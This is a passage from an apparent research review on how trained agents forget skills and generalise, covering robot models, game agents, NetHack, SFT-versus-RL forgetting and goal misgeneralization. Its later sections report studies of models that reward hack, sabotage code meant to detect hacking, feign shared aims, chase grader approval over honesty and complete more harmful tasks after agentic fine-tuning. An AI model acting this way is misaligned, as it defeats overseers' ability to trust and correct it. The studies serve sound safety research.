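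π0.5 appears in both sets of evidence, which makes it a useful check. On the LIBERO tasks with different goals, Zhou and colleagues found that it succeeded 38% of the time after they moved the objects, while OpenVLA and π0 never did. It also tolerated shifts about twice as large before its success fell to zero. Broad training therefore seems to have helped. But 38% is low for a model that can work in an unfamiliar kitchen, and the version they tested had been adapted to LIBERO. Narrow fine-tuning may have replaced some of its general habits with memorised positions, though the simulator's artificial images could also explain part of the drop.

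The home trials also leave out some of the changes that caused the most trouble in simulation. π0.5's robots carry their cameras on their wrists and between their arms, so moving to a new home changes the furniture and lighting but not the position of the cameras relative to the arms. The LIBERO-Plus tests moved the main camera but not the robot, which changes how positions in the image correspond to the robot's movements. A robot could therefore do well in 30 new homes and still fail if one of its cameras were knocked out of position.

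Different scoring rules also make the gap look wider. In Black and colleagues' home trials, a robot that puts three of four dishes in the sink scores about 75%, whereas LIBERO gives no credit for a partly completed task.

### Keeping pretrained knowledge during robot training

A base model learns from web data what objects such as drying racks look like. Fine-tuning it only on robot movements can erase that knowledge, and there are far too few robot demonstrations to replace it. Developers therefore try to train the model to control a robot while preserving what it learned from the web.

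The most direct way to protect a model's earlier abilities is to keep training it on the kind of data it learned them from. Both stages of π0.5's robot training included web data for captioning images, answering questions about them and locating objects. When Black and colleagues left this data out, the model's average score on familiar household tasks did not change significantly, but it became much worse at choosing the next subtask and at picking up objects from categories absent from the robot data.

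A second safeguard protects the pretrained network from the action expert attached to it. The expert's weights start out random, so its early errors can disturb the network. π0.5 delays this problem by training for 280,000 steps on tokens alone, then 80,000 with the expert. In May 2025, Physical Intelligence introduced knowledge insulation, which blocks those errors completely to preserve the network's internet-scale knowledge. The expert can use the network's internal signals, but the expert's training cannot change the network, which learns only from movement tokens and web data.

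Developers can also make the robot data more closely resemble the model's pretraining data. In 2025, Asher Hancock and colleagues proposed describing movements in ordinary language. Training low-rank adapters can then be enough for the model to learn the movements, so its original weights stay frozen.

A model can identify an object without using that information to guide its movements. Training on subtasks appears to help it do so. A version of π0.5 that had learned to name subtasks, but skipped this step when acting, did nearly as well as the full model and clearly better than one trained without subtask labels. GPT-4, which had broad knowledge of kitchens but no robot training, did worst of all the alternatives when it chose subtasks for π0.5.

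### SIMA 2 in games it had not played

Video games let researchers test agents in unfamiliar places without the cost of real robots. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, fine-tuned to play three-dimensional games. It takes the screen image as input and controls a keyboard and mouse, with no access to the game's internal state. According to the paper *SIMA 2* (2025), the model outputs its actions as structured text, which a program turns into key presses and mouse movements.

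Most of the training data came from people playing seven commercial games and three research environments. In some sessions, a player described the recording afterwards. In others, one person gave instructions while another carried them out, so each instruction came before the action. A smaller set added reasoning and dialogue, which Gemini Pro generated to fit successful recordings. The developers mixed in some of Gemini's ordinary pretraining data to protect the model's other abilities. After SFT, they trained the model with RL, using only the training environments and tasks whose success a program could check.

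Without this training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of the automatically scored tasks in those environments, and the larger Gemini Pro succeeded at 7.0%. SIMA 2's success rate was close to that of experienced human players and roughly double that of its predecessor, SIMA 1, which was not built on Gemini.

The attempt to protect its other abilities only partly succeeded. After SFT and RL, it scored 8% lower than the base model on a programming test, 15% lower on a mathematics test and 20% lower on a science test. The developers call this a minor regression, which understates the drops in mathematics and science. They found mixing in pretraining data crucial, but they report no scores for a version trained without it, so the size of its benefit is unknown.

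The developers measured SIMA 2's success rate in two games they had kept out of training: ASKA, a Viking survival game released in 2024, and Minecraft. In both, its success rate was more than ten percentage points higher than SIMA 1's. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 completed 26 of 50 types of task, including collecting coal and fighting zombies, while SIMA 1 completed only two. This count is generous because the agent tried each type from 15 different starting conditions.

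ASKA is a better test of unfamiliar settings than Minecraft, because the web is full of text and images about Minecraft. But ASKA still resembles the training games, several of which also involve gathering resources, crafting and building. Less formal trials used settings that were less like the training games. With a person giving instructions, SIMA 2 got through the first 15 to 20 minutes of The Gunk, a story-driven game with an unfamiliar suction tool. It also navigated photorealistic scenes generated by Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that creates interactive worlds.

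People with gaming experience who were new to these games succeeded on their first attempts at about 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks and 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks. The tasks were hard to complete within the time limits, but these success rates are a poor benchmark for SIMA 2 because people often ran out of time, whereas the agent more often failed because it explored badly. The researchers counted only first attempts because people learned the games within two or three tasks.

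SIMA 2 needed further training to improve in a new game, and its developers automated that training. One Gemini model uses a view of the game to set a task that the agent could plausibly do. SIMA 2 attempts the task, and another Gemini model scores the attempt from video on a scale of 0 to 100, where 50 counts as success. SIMA 2 then trains on its scored attempts, with no new human demonstrations.

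On a fixed set of ASKA tasks, the original agent scored at least 50 on fewer than a quarter. After several rounds of training, it scored at least 50 on all of them, and its average exceeded that of experienced human players. The same kind of Gemini judge that guided the training also gave these scores, so the agent may partly have learned to do whatever that judge scores highly. Progress through the game is better evidence. When a person gave instructions, the agent that had practised on self-set tasks built a shelter within an hour, but the original SIMA 2 did not.

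By then ASKA was no longer an unfamiliar game. To test whether such practice carries over, the developers had SIMA 2 train on tasks in Genie 3's city scenes, such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, then tested it in natural landscapes. Its scores rose on nearly all the city tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the nature tasks. The tasks mainly involved navigation, and Gemini again judged the results, so this is early evidence that the practice improved a general skill at finding things.

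## What fine-tuning makes a model forget

SIMA 2 lost some of Gemini's skill at mathematics and science while learning games that hardly needed either. Fine-tuning can also erase skills that the new task needs. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) shows this in NetHack, a dungeon game that generates new levels for every run.

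### Skills lost before the agent needs them

Wołczyk and colleagues started with a network that had learned by imitating 115 billion steps of play by AutoAscend, a hand-written program and the strongest NetHack bot at the time. The network scored over 5,000 points but rarely left the first level. They then fine-tuned it with a version of PPO, using the game's score as the reward.

Nearly all the early updates came from the first level. They changed weights that also controlled play on deeper levels, and the agent almost never went there, so nothing corrected the damage. To measure it, the researchers loaded saved games in which AutoAscend had just reached a deeper level and had the agent continue from there. Its play on those levels got worse, and so did its results in full games:

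| Training | Average score | Average dungeon level |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 776 | 1.06 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 647 | 1.02 |
| Fine-tuning with elastic weight consolidation | 3,976 | 1.41 |
| Fine-tuning with replay of expert states | 7,610 | 1.70 |
| Fine-tuning with kickstarting | 10,588 | 2.66 |

Plain fine-tuning erased the whole benefit of pretraining. The methods in the last three rows each add a penalty to protect it. Elastic weight consolidation penalizes changing the weights that mattered most to the pretrained policy. Replay penalizes the agent for forgetting what it knew in situations from AutoAscend's games. Kickstarting penalizes KL divergence from the pretrained policy in situations the agent itself reaches.

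Kickstarting gave the best score, but it could not protect the agent's skill on NetHack's branch of Sokoban levels, because the agent does not visit this deeper part of the dungeon early in training. Replay kept training the agent on those levels. The researchers also turned off a bonus for varied actions whenever they used a protective method, which may account for part of the improvement over plain fine-tuning.

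The same problem arises when pretraining covers only the end of a task. In one test, a simulated robot arm could already do the last two stages of a four-stage task and had to learn the first two. It forgot the later stages while learning the earlier ones, and did no better than an arm trained from scratch. With replay, it completed all four stages 80% of the time. Kickstarting failed here because it also kept the arm close to its pretrained behaviour in the early stages, where that behaviour was useless.

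Another of their tests shows the mechanism with a two-parameter policy. An agent walks right along a line to fetch an apple, then left to bring it home. Its probability of stepping right is $\sigma(wo+b)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and the observation $o$ indicates which way to go. Suppose $o$ is −0.1 on the way out and 0.1 on the return trip. Pretraining on the return trip can push $b$ to about −3 and leave $w$ near zero, so the agent steps left 95% of the time on both trips. To learn the way out, it has to raise $b$ to about 3, and then it also steps right 95% of the time on the return trip. Forgetting was worse when the apple was further away, because the agent took longer to reach the return trip again.

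The NetHack network had 33 million parameters and had learned only from game records. Wołczyk and colleagues did not study models with more than a billion parameters, so their results don't show how much a language model would forget.

### Distance from the base model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) studied a different kind of forgetting in language models, the loss of abilities unrelated to the new task. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool calls, using either SFT or GRPO without a KL penalty. Then they tested it on six general benchmarks, covering areas such as common sense, factual knowledge and programming. They also trained OpenVLA to pick up a can and tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

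The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings to compare SFT and RL at equal performance on the new task. RL left the older abilities almost unchanged, while SFT reduced them, most sharply after training on mathematics. SFT on the chemistry questions showed the same trade-off between new and old abilities in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

Their explanation is that forgetting depends on how far the model's behaviour on the new task has moved from the base model's, as measured by KL divergence. A task often has many good solutions, and RL tends to find one close to what the model already does. For example, suppose a model can take three actions, of which A and B succeed:

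| Action | Base model | Keeping only successes | Copying a teacher who always plays B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (succeeds) | 0.6 | 0.857 | 0 |
| B (succeeds) | 0.1 | 0.143 | 1 |
| C (fails) | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

Both trained policies succeed every time. Keeping only the successes divides the probabilities of A and B by 0.7, so the trained model's KL divergence from the original is $\ln(1/0.7) = 0.36$ nats. Copying the teacher gives a divergence of $\ln(1/0.1) = 2.30$ nats.

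These figures are averages over the new policy's actions, as in the usual KL penalty. The version of KL that best predicted forgetting averages over the base model's actions instead, and it becomes infinite if the probability of C falls to exactly zero. If training leaves each unwanted action with a probability of 0.001, this version is 1.46 for keeping successes and 5.32 for copying the teacher, so copying the teacher still has the larger value.

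A teacher who played A six times as often as B would leave an SFT model only 0.36 nats from the base. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this idea with a small network labeling images of digits, where any even label counted as correct for an even digit. When SFT used the correct labels closest to the network's existing predictions, the network forgot less than it did with RL. When SFT used labels from an RL-trained network, the network being trained forgot roughly as much as with RL. In this setting, forgetting depended more on the solution the data led to than on the choice between SFT and RL.

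KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71% in the language models. Measures of weight change explained 34% to 58% in the small network. Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that policy-gradient training finds the successful policy closest to the base model, but the proof covers only single-step tasks and relies on assumptions that neural networks do not generally meet.

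### Training on the model's own answers

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with more models. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. The SFT data were correct answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In the table, "gain" is the improvement on the trained task, and "drop" is the average decline on the other tasks, which also included mathematics and safety tests. Both are in percentage points.

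| Model and task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

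Chen and colleagues then removed parts of GRPO to find out what protected the model from forgetting. Dropping the KL penalty made little difference except for instruction-tuned Llama models. Models trained with REINFORCE, a plain policy-gradient method without group-relative advantages, also forgot little in most cases, though they often learned less. The remaining explanation was that RL protects the model by training it on answers it has just produced. Shenfeld and colleagues came to the same conclusion on the chemistry questions, where models trained with RL only on their successes forgot as little as those trained with GRPO.

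The example with three actions suggests a substitute for RL that takes less compute, which is to sample answers from the base model once and use the correct ones for SFT. The target is then exactly the policy 0.36 nats away. But when Chen and colleagues tried this with five answers per question, the models forgot a lot. Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks after training on its own MMLU answers, compared with 28.9 after training on the larger model's answers and 0.3 after GRPO.

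This is probably because the model learned those particular texts instead of the distribution they came from. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting, but the model then learned less of the new task, even with more passes through the data. Having the model write new answers at the start of each pass worked better. In tests with two Qwen models, this version of SFT learned the new task about as well as copying the larger model did, or better, and caused little or no forgetting. It also takes less compute than generating new answers at every update, as RL does.

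### How well KL divergence predicts forgetting

Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across their models, methods and tasks, a weaker relationship than Shenfeld and colleagues found. GRPO had both the smallest divergence and the least forgetting, but between the two kinds of SFT, larger divergence did not always come with more forgetting. On MMLU, training Llama-3.2-1B to copy the larger model produced more divergence than training it on its own answers (48.4 against 39.3), yet caused less forgetting.

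The measure is even harder to compare across tasks, and no single threshold could separate safe from harmful training here. GRPO on Countdown moved the same Llama model by 70.6 without reducing its other scores. SFT on Qwen2.5-1.5B's own MMLU answers moved that model by only 3.0, but it lost 14.0 points.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. This is weak evidence against the rule, because there were only six data points for each combination of model and task. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also suggests looking inside the network. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned to answer scientific questions faster with SFT than with RL, but SFT disrupted more of the internal circuits behind its earlier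 abilities.

### Working strategies and the choice of teacher

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a theory that helps explain why distance alone is not enough. It treats an answer as a choice of strategy followed by its execution. On the training problems, RL strengthens every strategy that works, while SFT strengthens only those the teacher demonstrated. These preferences carry over to other problems that the model represents similarly.

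Suppose A, B and C are strategies, and the preferences from the earlier example carry over completely to an older task on which only one of them works. The chance of choosing the right one is then:

| Strategy the older task needs | Base model | After RL | After copying B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.86 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.14 | 1 |
| C | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

RL does better if the older task needs A, and SFT does better if it needs B. If the task needs C, the model forgets it under either method. The distance from the base model is the same in every row, so it cannot determine which abilities survive.

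The RL column assumes a very small KL penalty. Without one, the theory predicts that the model will settle on A alone and lose B as well, though it would still be only 0.51 nats from the base. The proof also relies on simplified linear policies and unrelated training problems, so it illustrates a possible mechanism but does not establish what happens in a large model.

Cheng and colleagues compared the two methods by training Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on mathematics. The SFT demonstrations came from Qwen3-32B. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

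| Benchmark | Qwen base | Qwen SFT | Qwen RL | Gemma base | Gemma SFT | Gemma RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3 | 63.0 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 31.4 | 28.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 32.8 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 61.8 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 49.6 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse | 30.9 | 4.1 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 9.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 23.9 | 68.1 |

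SFT lowered Qwen's scores on ten of the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics and Gemma's on all 14. RL lowered Qwen's scores on six and Gemma's on ten, usually by much less. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the Qwen student lost less from SFT because its teacher came from the same family and used strategies the student already tended to use. That is plausible, but Gemma, unlike Qwen, had already been instruction-tuned, so it may have had more to lose.

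The gap between SFT and RL is also partly due to settings, since SFT used a learning rate 50 times as high as RL's. Both SFT models scored exactly zero on two benchmarks, which seems more likely to come from answers that were in the wrong format or cut off by the length limit than from a complete loss of knowledge.

On GPQA-Diamond, the Qwen SFT model beat the RL model by almost nine points. The SFT model had also learned far more mathematics from its teacher, so its lead probably reflects new reasoning ability as much as better retention. The clearest case of SFT forgetting less than RL is still the small digit network with specially chosen labels.

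RL can make a model forget a method even in a field the model is training on. RL on both mathematics and programming raised another Qwen model's average success on a set of programming problems from 19.7% to 31.6%. One of those problems requires an efficient way to add up differences between up to 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, sometimes by sorting the numbers first. The RL model never solved it, because every program it wrote was too slow.

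### From single answers to long interaction

Most of these language-model experiments score one answer to one prompt. Even the tool-use tests mainly check whether the model writes the right calls. In one of Cheng and colleagues' examples, a prompt asks for five facts about axolotls, and the base model correctly makes one call. After RL on mathematics, the model makes the same call, but then writes further turns of the conversation itself and repeats the call, so it fails the test. Agent software could prevent this error by pausing the model after its first call and returning the real result. The drop in the ToolUse score may therefore overstate what an agent would lose in practice.

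Single-answer tests can also miss changes in how well a model acts over many turns. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that multi-turn RL mainly improves an agent's ability to recover from errors and keep going, without making every individual action better. A benchmark of single actions would not detect whether a model had gained these skills or later lost them.

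The NetHack result is stronger evidence against the idea that training on a model's own output prevents forgetting, because PPO trained that agent on its own play and it still forgot. When a model trains on a set of questions, every kind of question can come up throughout training, but an agent in a long game sees the later levels only if it survives the earlier ones. For the same reason, KL divergence measured on the agent's own play can stay small while the agent loses skills on levels it no longer reaches.

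It is unclear how strongly this affects large language models, which start with much broader knowledge and usually get far fewer updates. In the text environments, Xi and colleagues found little forgetting, but Liu and colleagues found wider losses. Models can also gain and then lose abilities within one training run. *Agentic-OPD* (2026) cites forgetting scores of 6.4% to 56.1% for mathematical abilities that models showed partway through SFT or RL. It sets out to look for the same pattern in agents by saving 100 checkpoints from one RL run.

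*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses a simplified model with one old behaviour and one new one to prove why it can be necessary to mix in old data, as the developers of π0.5 and SIMA 2 did. If SFT uses only new data, its loss keeps falling as probability moves from the old behaviour to the new one, until the old behaviour has no probability left. For an agent with a long task, the old data also needs to cover the task's later stages, as AutoAscend's recorded Sokoban levels did in NetHack.

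## When a wrong goal or a shortcut carries over to new situations

In a new situation, an agent can fail because it has forgotten a skill it needs, or because it keeps its skills but uses them for the wrong purpose. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call the first a failure of capability generalization and the second goal misgeneralization. The Snake player that kept steering towards apples after a warning that they cost a point was a small example of goal misgeneralization. Such failures can be more dangerous because a competent agent can use its skills to bring about a bad outcome, while an incompetent one mostly causes accidents.

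### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10. Langosco and colleagues put the coin at the right-hand end of every training level, next to a wall. They used PPO to train a network on screen pixels, with no pretraining.

When the coin was moved to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

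The training reward could not have prevented this, because "go to the coin" and "go right" lead to the same actions in every training level and both earn 10 points. Trained with PPO, the network learned whichever goal was easier, and more training on the same levels would not have rewarded one goal over the other.

"Goal" here describes the agent's behaviour, and more than one description can fit. For example, the agent might have been heading for the end wall. To test this, Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the wall, and it kept going right all 114 times it got there. PPO's critic, however, gave its highest values to positions next to the wall, so the policy and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin.

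A substitute goal can also be useful only up to a point. In another game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it could not use.

In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coin over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. However, in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese near one corner, Langosco and colleagues' agent kept relying on location until the cheese could appear over quite a large area during training.

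### Choosing levels that expose the wrong goal

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why training may not correct a wrong goal that rarely conflicts with the intended one. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and the two goals conflict in one training level out of 1,000. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly then loses at most 0.001 on average, and training may well stop that close to the best possible score.

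They propose choosing training levels by regret, the same idea as in bandit problems, here calculated for a single level $\theta$ from a policy's expected score $V$:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

If the agent ignores the cheese, its regret is high wherever the cheese is away from the corner. A program that selects levels for high regret will keep choosing these until the agent learns to go to the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum, its score is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible for any new mixture of the same levels. The basic version of the proof assumes the agent can see everything about the level.

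In grid-world tests, regret-based methods were more robust than training on a fixed random mixture, but they still sometimes produced agents with the wrong goal. The approach also requires a simulator that can create levels that reveal the wrong goal, and a reward that is correct in those levels.

### When the reward pays for the shortcut

In CoinRun, the reward was correct, but the agent scored badly once the coin moved. In reward hacking, an agent instead earns a high reward by doing something its designers did not want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the cause of such behavior goal misspecification, and gives the example of an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. The office agent that learned to perfect the rewarded openings of its attempts is another example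 of reward hacking, and forced completion in tool-using agents may be related.

The main study of how reward hacking affects behaviour elsewhere is *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in November 2025. They told a pretrained model about possible shortcuts, either through further training on synthetic documents that described them or through hints in the prompt. They then chose coding environments from Anthropic's production training in which a program could pass the tests without solving the problem. When they trained the model in these environments with RL, it learned to use the shortcuts.

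It also began to behave badly in evaluations unrelated to passing coding tests. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Jan Betley and colleagues had named this kind of spread of bad behavior "emergent misalignment" earlier that year, after finding that SFT on insecure code made models give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

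The Anthropic researchers then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of safety training in which the reward reflects people's judgements of the model's answers. After RLHF on ordinary chat prompts, the model behaved well in chat-like tests but continued to misbehave in agent tasks.

Three remedies worked better. The first was to prevent the model from hacking, and the second was to use a wider variety of situations in safety training. The third, inoculation prompting, tells the model during training that the shortcut is acceptable. With this prompting, the model still hacked in nearly every attempt, but misaligned behaviour elsewhere fell by 75–90%.

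A plausible reason is that a model that cheats against its instructions also learns to disobey more generally, while a model that has permission to cheat does not. In SFT, inoculation also reduces the unwanted behaviour itself. Anthropic's related explanation is that if the prompt already produces the behaviour, training puts less pressure on the model to learn it.

### Attempts to repeat the result

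*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the main effect by training Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests and hints about the shortcuts in the prompt. By the end, the models that had learned to hack did so in almost every attempt. Their score for misaligned behaviour rose as they hacked more often. The score combined automated conversations with two scenarios, one where the model could blackmail someone to avoid monitoring and one where it could frame a colleague. Models trained with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

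They also tried to inoculate the model before RL by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. Afterwards the model spoke favourably of hacking, even under hostile questioning. But once RL had taught it to hack, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to hack without training on the documents. A model's stated approval of a behaviour is therefore poor evidence of how learning that behaviour will affect it.

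However, the documents could create a new association. When another set linked reward hacking with consequentialist reasoning, the models that later learned to hack gave more consequentialist answers. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents failed as inoculation because they had to override an existing association between cheating and bad character. They tested only one model and one environment, and a larger or more specific set of documents might work better.

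Other attempts had weaker results. Jose and Stastny cite a replication at the UK AI Security Institute that found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. The replication used open models from the Olmo and GPT-OSS families, which learned to hack consistently, but their broader misbehaviour varied a lot between models and tests. The non-profit Redwood Research trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 to hack in a wide range of coding environments without telling them about the shortcuts beforehand. The hacking carried over to some unfamiliar environments, but the researchers found almost no broader misalignment.

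OpenAI ran some of the Anthropic study's tests on training checkpoints of its o3 model and also found no misaligned behaviour, although successful reward hacking had been very rare in that training.

### How artificial is the effect?

One objection is that the researchers described cheating to the model before training it. The Redwood result partly supports this objection, because its models got no descriptions and showed almost no broader change. Jose and Stastny found the effect with hints in the prompt alone, so synthetic documents are not necessary. But those hints also described cheating, so neither positive result shows what happens when a model discovers shortcuts unaided. Redwood's experiment also used different models and a wider range of shortcuts, either of which could explain its different result. A direct test would train the same model in the same environments with and without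 the descriptions.

The settings are artificial in other ways. Jose and Stastny's incorrect tests made honest success nearly impossible, and both of their scenarios offered the model an obvious chance to do harm. Anthropic used production environments, which partly answers this objection, but its researchers selected ones with known weaknesses. The results show that the behavior can spread to new situations, but they don't estimate how often this happens in ordinary training.

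Model size does not explain the disagreement well. Llama has 70 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, but Redwood's Kimi K2.5 is much larger than Llama and showed less spread. The type of model and its earlier safety training may matter more.

Studies agree more closely that learning one shortcut can lead a model to take others. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checker. After fine-tuning on some of the exploits, GPT-OSS models hacked more on the others whether or not the prompt asked them to, while Qwen models did so only when asked. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports that exploits can carry over to new tasks and that one model can pass them on to another. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that could honestly solve arithmetic puzzles switched to easier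 exploits, but the paper leaves open whether such hacking spreads beyond code.

### Working for the grader

A model trained with RL could learn to do what its designers want, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. In training, these two goals usually lead to the same behavior, just as going for the coin and going to the end of the level did. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*.

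They trained two copies of a model on synthetic documents with opposite claims. In one set, the grader rewards a certain coding style and the developer prefers the alternative. In the other set, their preferences are reversed. The difference between the copies shows whose preference the model follows:

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(\text{grader prefers } f) - \text{rate}_f(\text{developer prefers } f),$$

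where $\text{rate}_f$ is how often the model uses style $f$. If it uses the style 80% of the time when the grader prefers it and 30% when the developer does, the gap is 50 points. Comparing two copies matters because documents about a style could make any model use it more.

The gap grew over the course of an o3 training run that included no safety training. Comparisons between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed much less. The late checkpoint's honesty also depended more on what the documents said the grader rewarded. In one test, it could finish a task only by breaking a promise not to use a restricted tool. A model like this could pass every honesty test where it expects honesty to be rewarded and still lie elsewhere.

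The method relies on the kind of documents that failed to inoculate Jose and Stastny's model. That is less of a problem here because the preferences of a fictional grader are new information, so the documents do not have to override an old association.

Højmark and colleagues also tested Redwood's models. For one style, gpt-oss-120b's average gap was 33 points before its training in reward hacking and 86 afterwards. Kimi K2.5 changed far less. gpt-oss-120b became much more responsive to what a grader wanted without becoming broadly malicious, so a test that looked only for malicious behaviour would have missed the change.

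Newer models show similar signs. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.8 says that a monitor of the model's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled RL episodes. The company's report on Fable 5 says that the model increasingly tracked whether it could exploit its environment for reward, and that this could affect its behavior. Awareness of a grader is weaker evidence than the gap, because a model can be aware of a grader and still follow the user.

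### Remedies that hide the problem

The Anthropic model's good behaviour in chat and bad behaviour as an agent may be part of a more general pattern. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. When 20% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when the prompt told it to format its answers as a Python string. The harmless data had taught the model to behave well in conversation, but the model still behaved badly in contexts that looked like code.

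Further training on 10,000 harmless conversations worked better after the model had learned only from insecure code, lowering the rate with the coding format to about 0.4%. Inoculation also left a trigger when Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that called for such answers. Repeating that prompt at test time produced misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time when another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them. The second case is closer to RL, but these were SFT experiments, so they do not show how large the effect would be in Anthropic's training.

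A coding agent regularly works in contexts that resemble its training, so good behavior in chat tests is weak evidence that it is safe. Tests need to include the formats, tools and prompts used in training.

Stopping SFT early can help prevent broad misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models mastered the narrow task before they became broadly misaligned. With GPT-4o, reducing the learning rate to 3% of its usual value removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. Early stopping is less promising for reward hacking, because misalignment rose as soon as hacking did in Jose and Stastny's runs.

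The more direct remedy is to stop rewarding shortcuts. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares penalties for detected hacking with inoculation prompting on Qwen3-4B. The best methods performed about as well as training in an environment with no loopholes, without a significant increase in hacking. But penalties depend on a monitor to catch the hacking, and imperfect monitors made this harder. More RL with the same faulty reward does not replace fixing the reward. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models in simple grid worlds designed for safety research and found that RL did not correct their failures.

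### Harmless training and harmful requests

Agents can become less safe even when their training data contains no cheating. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) used SFT to train models on ordinary demonstrations of web browsing or of solving tasks by writing code, then gave the models harmful requests. The table shows percentages before and after fine-tuning.

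| Model | Harmful web tasks completed | Harmful web tasks refused | Harmful code tasks completed | Harmful code tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 → 62 | 32 → 8 | 43 → 66 | 15 → 3 |
| GLM-4-9B | 27 → 54 | 3 → 5 | 63 → 72 | 14 → 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14 → 57 | 3 → 13 | 58 → 86 | 6 → 3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | | | 30 → 42 | 40 → 37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | | | 50 → 78 | 20 → 3 |

Every model completed more harmful tasks after fine-tuning. Hahm and colleagues describe this as a consistent loss of safety, with fewer refusals, but on the web tasks only Llama refused less. Qwen refused more often and still completed four times as many harmful tasks as before. Much of that increase probably came from Qwen getting better at using websites, since its earlier failures were due more to incompetence than to caution.

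Llama's results on code are better evidence of greater willingness to do harmful tasks. After fine-tuning, its success rate on harmless household tasks, which it solved by writing code, was still 72%, but its completion rate on harmful tasks rose by 23 percentage points and its refusal rate on them fell by 13.

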